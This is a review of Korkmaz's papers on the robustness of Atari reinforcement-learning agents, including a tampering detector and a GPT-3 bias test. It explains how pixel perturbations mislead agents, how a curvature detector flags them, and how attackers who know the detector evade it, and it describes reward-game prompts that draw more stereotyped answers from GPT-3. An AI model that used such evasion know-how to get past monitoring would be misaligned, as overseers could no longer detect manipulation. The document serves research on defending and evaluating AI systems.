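The defended agent did better in five of the eight cases and worse in two, with one tie. The brightness result in Pong is the opposite of what one would expect from Korkmaz's claim. But the defended agent lost nearly every point in Pong under the other three changes, so the defence gave little protection.

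Sun and colleagues credit Korkmaz as the only earlier researcher to point out the limits of small pixel changes in reinforcement learning, but they object that her natural changes leave the meaning of the picture intact. In Pong, for example, the ball stays in the same place relative to the paddles when the screen brightens. A defence called DMBP, which uses an image-generating model to reconstruct the true screen, kept the Pong score between 14.6 and 20 under all four changes. After fine-tuning, it scored 20 under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other, settings at which every Pong agent Korkmaz tested had failed. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend attacks that alter the meaning, such as erasing a pedestrian from a driving scene. Their objection matters more for security than for reliability, because an agent that gets the move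 wrong when the right move hasn't changed has failed at something basic.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Korkmaz's. An agent's resistance to small pixel changes is a poor guide to its resistance to natural ones, and which training method does better varies with the change and the game. That is reason enough to test agents on several kinds of change, but it doesn't establish that standard training is more robust in general.

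Korkmaz went further in the title of a 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*. The paper adds no new evidence. Korkmaz explains in the full text, titled simply *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that it summarises published results, including the transfer of perturbations to adversarially trained agents.

### The values of actions not taken

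Korkmaz's other criticism concerns the defences' effect on Q-values. It began with a short workshop paper, *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021), in which Korkmaz made agents take their second-ranked action in a fraction of the states they visited. SA-DDQN agents lost more of their score than standard agents did. In BankHeist, the standard agent's loss never exceeded 0.55, even when Korkmaz changed its action in a large share of states. Korkmaz suggested that SA-DDQN makes Q-values less accurate by protecting the top-ranked action, and that it might also inflate them.

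The ICLR 2026 paper *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea with theorems, a second test and newer defences. It uses "counterfactuality" to mean accurate Q-values for actions the agent didn't take. Korkmaz claims that standard training produces such values and that forcing decisions to stay constant under small changes destroys them.

The new test makes the agent take its lowest-ranked action instead. If the Q-values are in the right order, this should lower performance more than taking the second-ranked one. The table gives the share of the possible performance loss, averaged over all fractions of changed states from 0 to 1.

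| Game | Standard: second-ranked | Standard: lowest-ranked | Adversarial: second-ranked | Adversarial: lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

Standard agents lost more with the lowest-ranked action, though only slightly more in Freeway. Adversarially trained agents lost less with it in all three games.

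The reversal is better evidence than the comparison between agents, because a large loss from the second-ranked action could mean that this action really is much worse than the first and that the agent's Q-values correctly reflect this. The reversal might be an effect of repetition, since a Q-value predicts the result of taking an action once and then playing as usual, while this test repeats the action many times. But in one set of results the lowest-ranked action did less harm than the second-ranked one at every fraction, including the small ones where repetition matters least.

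Korkmaz describes the values of the untaken actions as random. Random values would make the two losses about equal, so a consistent reversal suggests that something in the training causes it.

One of the paper's theorems may explain this. In a game with two states and three actions, the true values of the actions in one state might be 1, 0.10 and 0.09. Raising the first and third by 10% and lowering the second by 10% gives 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099. This widens the gap between the best action and the next-best one, which reduces SA-DDQN's penalty by more than the errors add to the rest of the loss. The total loss is therefore lower for the wrong values, which overstate the value of the best action and reverse the order of the other two.

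However, the penalty in this theorem has no limit $c$. With $c$ at 0.5 and small perturbations, the true values would already have the lowest possible penalty, so distorting them would not reduce it. The theorem applies to SA-DDQN's actual training only where the lead is smaller than $c$.

The other theorem is about any method that keeps decisions constant within a distance $\epsilon$. It describes two states that are a distance of 1 apart. In the first state, the best action is worth $\epsilon/10$ and its rival 0. In the second, the same actions are worth 0.8 and 1. If Q-values are linear, they change along straight lines between the two states, and the lines cross at a distance of

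$$\frac{\epsilon}{2+\epsilon}$$

from the first state. This is less than $\epsilon$, so an agent with the true values changes its decision within the protected range. Korkmaz points out that values of 0.8 and 0.7 in the first state would prevent this, but would overestimate the best action by a factor of $8/\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, that turns a true value of 0.005 into 0.8. A much smaller distortion would be enough. Along the line between the states, one could raise the best action's value to 0.011, or avoid overestimation by only lowering its rival's value to −0.006. So constant decisions sometimes require wrong Q-values, but the theorem doesn't show that the errors must be large or must be overestimates.

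The experiments provide stronger evidence about overestimation. Adversarially trained agents assigned higher Q-values to their top-ranked actions than standard agents did, while earning similar scores. In the supplementary material of *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz also reports inflated values for an agent trained with RADIAL. In RoadRunner, taking this agent's second-ranked action reduced performance more than taking the standard agent's did, while taking its lowest-ranked action reduced performance less.

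These errors need not affect ordinary play, because an agent that always takes its top-ranked action never uses the other values. They would matter if something blocked that action, or if a person relied on the Q-values to judge the alternatives. Korkmaz sees a deeper problem and calls the defended agents "misaligned" with human decision-making, citing brain-imaging studies in which people's brains encoded the values of options they rejected. This is a narrow use of "misaligned", since ranking rejected actions badly is not evidence that an agent pursues goals people don't want.

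### Newer defences

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newest method in Korkmaz's tests. Korkmaz calls it ORP, for "optimal robust policy", and its developers call the trained agent CAR-DQN. Zhang and colleagues had shown that robustness and ordinary performance can conflict. In their three-state example, an attacker can mislead the policy that is optimal without attacks but has no effect on one that acts at random. Li and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if small perturbations never change which action is truly best. Under that assumption, the ordinary optimal Q-values are also optimal under attack.

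This doesn't contradict Korkmaz's theorem about the two states. Li and colleagues' proof concerns the ideal Q-values, while Korkmaz's concerns a linear function that has to approximate them and may be unable to match them without changing its decision nearby. Their method should also help because it tries to reduce the largest error in the Q-values across nearby images, while SA-DDQN only protects the top action's lead. Korkmaz nevertheless reports that ORP agents, like the others, lost more than standard agents with the second-ranked action and less with the lowest-ranked one.

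*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports that the newer method scores 49,398 on RoadRunner without an attack and 47,526 under the more damaging of two attacks at 1/255 per pixel. Both scores are roughly 6 or 7% higher than the certified SA-DDQN agent's. The attacks make only small pixel changes, so these results don't answer Korkmaz's criticism about natural image changes.

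The developers of SA-DDQN, RADIAL and ORP do not appear to have replied to Korkmaz in print, and no other group seems to have repeated the test with second-ranked and lowest-ranked actions. The closest thing to outside agreement comes from Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They also criticise methods that force an agent to act the same way in nearby states, because performance suffers when an attack succeeds, and they find methods that prepare for the worst case too cautious when there is no attack. But they propose a new defence, in which the agent weighs what the true state might be, given that someone may have tampered with the image. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier defences on Atari games, simulated robots and a driving task.

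## Detecting and diagnosing fragility, and Korkmaz's views on AI safety

If training can't remove an agent's sensitive directions, an operator may at least want to know when someone exploits them. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen proposed a test that examines each screen image as it arrives and flags those that look tampered with. A year later, in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz looked at many states together to find what an agent is most sensitive to over a whole run of play.

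### How the detector works

The test uses a loss that measures how firmly the agent prefers its chosen action. Let $a^*$ be the action the agent prefers on the observed image $s_0$, and let $\pi(a^*|s)$ be the probability that the policy gives this action on an image $s$. The loss is

$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a^*|s).$$

It is close to 0 when the agent is almost certain of $a^*$ and rises as other actions become more attractive. The test then has four steps:

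1. Compute the gradient of the loss at $s_0$, and choose a small step $\eta$ in the direction given by the signs of its entries.
2. Predict the loss after that step, assuming that it changes in a straight line.
3. Compute the actual loss after the step and subtract the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(s_0) = J(s_0+\eta) - \big[J(s_0) + \nabla J(s_0)\cdot\eta\big].$$

4. Flag the image if this gap is more than $t$ standard deviations from its average in a run without tampering.

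Suppose the loss is 0.20, the straight line predicts 0.30 after the step, and the actual value is 0.24, a gap of −0.06. If gaps in normal play average −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, this image passes. An image with a gap of −0.01 is five standard deviations from the average, so a threshold of three standard deviations would flag it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

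The gap measures curvature, or how far the loss bends away from a straight line, and is negative when the loss bends downwards. Computing it takes one gradient and two policy evaluations, and the detector needs no examples of attacks for training.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tried a simpler test that adds random noise to the image and records how much the loss changes. If the loss were nearly linear around each image, these changes would average about zero for both clean and tampered images. In the experiments, the two averages clearly differed, which suggested that curvature was worth measuring directly.

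### Why tampering might leave a trace

The theoretical argument treats the attacker as someone solving a minimisation problem. The attacker wants the agent to take some other action, and looks for an image that makes this action likely while staying close to the true image $s_0$. In symbols, the attacker minimises

$$f(s) = J_{\text{target}}(s) + D(s),$$

where $J_{\text{target}}$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen action and $D$ measures the distance from $s_0$. Suppose the attacker reaches a local minimum, a point from which no small change lowers $f$ any further. At such a point $f$ can't bend downwards in any direction. If $D$ bends upwards by at most $c$, then $J_{\text{target}}$ can bend downwards by at most $c$, because otherwise the sum would bend downwards too:

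$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J_{\text{target}}\big) \ge -c.$$

The left-hand side is the most negative curvature in any direction. When the attack succeeds, the attacker's target becomes the agent's preferred action, so the bound applies to the same loss that the detector measures.

Clean images have no similar constraint. Training adjusts the network's weights, not the images, so it doesn't move them to points where the loss can't bend downwards. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore expect more negative curvature at clean images than at tampered ones, and the experimental results generally matched this prediction.

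They acknowledge that the assumption of a local minimum is "violated in practice", since real attacks often minimise something else or stop early, but argue that the prediction still holds qualitatively. However, the detector caught at least 99.4% of perturbations from Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, which doesn't search for a minimum, and did worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which fits the theory much better. Something other than the theorem, perhaps the size of the changes, must explain part of the detector's success.

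The test also faces a mathematical difficulty because Atari agents usually have networks made of rectified linear units, which make the Q-values piecewise linear in the pixels. Within one linear piece, this loss can be flat or curve upwards, but never downwards. Clean and tampered images then both satisfy the bound automatically, so the negative gaps at clean images must come from steps that cross between pieces. The test can still work with steps of that size, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

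### Detection rates

The experiments used agents with standard training in seven Atari games. The table gives the share of Carlini-Wagner perturbations that each test detected when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of clean images. The odds test, which Roth and colleagues had earlier designed for image classifiers, measures how noise changes the relative odds of the possible answers.

| Game | Curvature test | Random-noise test | Odds test | Curvature test, attacker knows the detector |
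|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 69.5% | 3.6% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 64.2% | 1.8% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 51.6% | 0.4% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 78.5% | 1.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 65.7% |

The curvature test detected between 71% and 99% of the perturbations when the attacker ignored it, and between 38% and 85% when the attacker tried to evade it. The detection rate fell slightly in Robotank but by more than half in Alien.

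Testing against an informed attacker is a strength of the paper, because many defences have looked good until someone designed an attack for them. For example, an attack that had already broken the odds test for image classifiers reduced that test's detection rate to below 2% in six Atari games, while the curvature test still caught at least 86%.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that perturbations harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. The last column of the table covers only attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the agent's performance. An attacker willing to do less damage might escape detection more often, and other researchers might find a better way to evade the test.

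Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker perturbs 10 of 1,000 states and the detector catches 85% of them, as it did in Pong. It would raise about 8.5 true alarms and, from the other 990 states, about 9.9 false ones, so more than half of all alarms would be false. At the 38% detection rate for an informed attacker in Seaquest, true alarms would fall to 3.8 while false ones stayed at 9.9. Rare attacks are a realistic worry because other researchers have designed some that perturb states only at well-chosen moments.

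An attacker who perturbs every state is much easier to catch. Even with a 38% detection rate, the chance of missing ten perturbed states in a row would be below 1% if the misses were independent. They probably aren't, since consecutive screens look alike, but the operator would still have many chances to notice.

The experiments measure how often the detector raises an alarm but don't address what the agent should do next. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes the usual approach as skipping the suspicious observation, which suits settings where the agent doesn't have to act on every observation. Skipping is harder for a car in traffic, which often has to act before it gets a cleaner image.

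### Was it the first detector?

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen incorrectly describe their method as the first to investigate detecting adversarial manipulations in deep reinforcement learning. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, had tested a detector on five Atari games six years earlier. Their system predicts the current screen from previous screens and actions. It then compares what the agent would do on the predicted screen with what it would do on the observed one, and a large difference suggests tampering. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, also combined detection with a repair step for continuous control tasks.

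The 2023 paper does not cite Lin's 2017 paper on detection, though it cites another 2017 paper, also with Lin as first author, about when to attack. The narrower claim that this was the first detector for reinforcement learning based on the curvature of the loss may well be true.

Lin and colleagues had to train a prediction model on a million frames for each Atari game, and they assumed that the attacker didn't know about their detector. The curvature test needs no such model and was tested against attackers who knew about it. But Lin and colleagues' agent, once it detects an attack, can keep playing by acting on the predicted screen. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not compare the two methods directly.

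### Finding an agent's main sensitivity

The detector reveals little about natural changes such as rotation, because these don't come from minimising a loss. The method in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers both natural and computed changes, but it is meant to describe an agent's weaknesses rather than detect the changes.

For each state $s_i$, Korkmaz computes the gradient $g_i$ of a loss like the one above. This is the direction in which a small change to the image most quickly undermines the agent's preferred action. The next task is to summarise thousands of such directions in one. A plain average would be misleading, because two gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out even though both show sensitivity to the same pixels. Korkmaz instead looks for the direction $z$, of length 1, that has the largest average squared overlap with the gradients:

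$$G_S = \arg\max_{\lVert z\rVert=1}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z\cdot g_i)^2.$$

The solution is the top eigenvector of the matrix

$$M(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

which means the direction that this matrix stretches the most. Korkmaz calls it the principal direction.

Suppose, for example, that each state is an image with only two pixels, and that three states have gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The average gradient is (0, 1/3), which wrongly suggests that only the second pixel matters. The matrix has diagonal entries of 6 for the first pixel and 1/3 for the second, with zeros elsewhere, so the principal direction is the first pixel. Because the matrix squares the gradients, one that is three times as long counts nine times as much, so a few very sensitive states can determine the result.

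The principal direction has one entry per pixel, so Korkmaz can display it as a picture. In Pong it highlighted the area where the agent's paddle moves. Unlike KMAP, the 2021 method that blanked one pixel at a time, the principal direction can also capture pixels that matter only when they change together.

To compare two sets of states, $S$ and $S'$, Korkmaz uses a correlation score:

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{G_{S'}^{\top} M(S)\, G_{S'}}{G_{S}^{\top} M(S)\, G_{S}}.$$

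The numerator measures how sensitive the agent is, in the original states $S$, to the principal direction of the altered states $S'$. The denominator is the highest value any direction could reach, so the score lies between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, a change that moved the principal direction to the second pixel would score (1/3)/6, or about 0.06. But a high score doesn't always mean the two directions are similar. If the agent were equally sensitive to both pixels, either direction would score 1.

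Games include some randomness, so Korkmaz first compared two runs without any alteration. The table gives these scores next to those for several changes.

| Game | Repeat run | Carlini-Wagner | Compression | Rotation | Blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
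| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In BankHeist, the score fell from 0.84 for a repeat run to 0.28 under Carlini-Wagner perturbations and 0.10 under blurring. Korkmaz attributes such drops to changes in the agent's non-robust features and suggests that the scores could help identify the type of attack. Identifying the attack would be hard in Freeway, where Carlini-Wagner perturbations barely lowered the score.

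The attribution is also open to doubt. An agent that sees altered images plays differently and so reaches different parts of the game, where it might have been sensitive to other pixels anyway. The repeat run accounts only for chance. Korkmaz could have isolated the direct effect of the alterations by applying them to recorded images from a normal run. Rotation also moves every object on the screen, so the sensitive pixels would move even if the agent still relied on the same objects.

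Korkmaz then applied the method to agents trained with SA-DDQN. Their principal directions were concentrated in small separate patches, away from the areas that mattered for standard agents, which agrees with the KMAP results. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from state to state than for standard agents. An agent like this could be stable most of the time but very easy to mislead at certain moments. However, Korkmaz plots standardised gradients, which show how uneven the sensitivity is but not which agent is more sensitive on average.

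Korkmaz proposes that developers use these pictures during training. If a picture shows a fragile feature, they could change how the game presents its states so that the agent stops relying on it. The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it.

### What Korkmaz means by "misaligned"

The 2024 paper concludes that certified adversarial training still produces "misaligned" policies, meaning policies whose decisions depend on details that a person would ignore. In AI safety, the word usually refers to unwanted goals, a different problem from both this one and the misranked Q-values that Korkmaz criticises in the ICLR 2026 paper.

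People worry about systems with unwanted goals in large part because such systems might see the world accurately and act very competently. A Pong agent that loses because the screen is slightly tilted still has the goal of winning, if it has a goal at all.

In the 2026 paper's claim of "a fundamental trade-off between safety and alignment", "safety" means resistance to small changes in the image and "alignment" means accurate values for the actions an agent didn't take. With the usual meanings of those words, the claim would be an alarming one about AI in general. The experiments on Atari games bear on the narrower trade-off.

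Some methods deliberately widen the gap in Q-value between the best action and the second-best. Korkmaz argues that they should stop widening it before this disturbs the order of the other actions. Korkmaz also worries that conference honours for adversarial training methods will draw researchers into work whose drawbacks they haven't examined.

### Statements on AI safety

Korkmaz's most direct statement about AI risk is the impact statement in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Korkmaz writes there that the safety risks of AI are more prominent than ever, and mentions large language models and self-driving vehicles. Korkmaz calls it crucial to understand the problems a policy might cause before it is deployed, and cites a news report on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Korkmaz also notes that governments are drawing up rules for AI, but doesn't express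 support or opposition.

In slides from February 2026, Korkmaz focuses more on security, asking how far people can trust an agent's decisions and stressing how little an attacker needs to know. Because some perturbations transfer between agents and games, the attacker may not need to know the target's network, training algorithm or even the game it learned. Natural changes don't require access to any policy. The concern is reasonable, although the transfer between games was uneven and an attacker still needs a way to alter what the agent sees.

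The slides also say that research on robust reinforcement learning "does not even ask the right research question" and that robust agents generalise less well than standard ones. The mixed results on natural changes don't justify such a general statement.

The AAAI tutorial in February 2025 extended the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. Korkmaz, in *AI Safety*, the tutorial's abstract, calls the safety and reliability of these models an open problem and promises to show why current ways of training "fall short". All five references in the abstract are to Korkmaz's own papers on reinforcement learning, so they offer little direct evidence about language models. (In its tutorial list, AAAI (2025) still described Korkmaz as a PhD candidate, which means that Korkmaz completed the doctorate after that description and before February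 2026.)

In *Disclosing the Biases in Large Language Models via Reward Based Interrogation*, Korkmaz (2022) tested whether the gender bias of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, depends on the form of the question. The conference's website lists the work as *Revealing the Bias in Large Language Models via Reward Structured Questions*. In the usual test, the model completes a sentence about an occupation with a gendered word. Korkmaz turned this into a guessing game in which each card has an occupation on one side and a gender on the other. A correct guess earns a reward of 100 in one version and wins the game in another.

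The table gives the average probabilities for six of the lowest-paid and six of the highest-paid occupations in the United States.

| Question | Lowest-paid: female | Lowest-paid: male | Highest-paid: female | Highest-paid: male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence | 72.9% | 23.3% | 16.0% | 76.0% |
| Game with a reward | 89.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 92.6% |
| Game to win | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 95.7% |

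The answers clearly became more stereotyped in the games, but the paper's conclusion exaggerates the effect by claiming that the model assigned the lowest-paid jobs to women "310.9 times more". The probability for women rose by a factor of about 1.4, while 310.9 is the factor by which the probability for men fell.

Someone who wants to win the game should always guess the more common gender in an occupation, even if the split is only 60 to 40, so a probability near 100% needn't reflect a stronger belief. The model also gave the two cards opposite genders every time, although the rules didn't require it, which could exaggerate the contrast between occupations.

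Korkmaz concludes that fine-tuning a model on examples of gender bias fixes the problem only for similar questions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare a model before and after such training. The results better support the conclusion that one style of question is not enough to measure a model's bias, much as one kind of image change is not enough to measure an agent's robustness.

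The bias paper also contains Korkmaz's clearest comment on what AI should be aligned with. Korkmaz points out that women in many countries still earn less than men for the same work, and asks, without answering, whether artificial general intelligence should reflect human values or have better values than those that current social and political norms enforce. This question is in some tension with the 2026 paper on Q-values, which treats human decision-making as the standard for agents to match, though that paper is about how people compare options, not their moral values.

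These papers, slides and abstracts, and Korkmaz's website, contain no position on a particular AI law and no estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.
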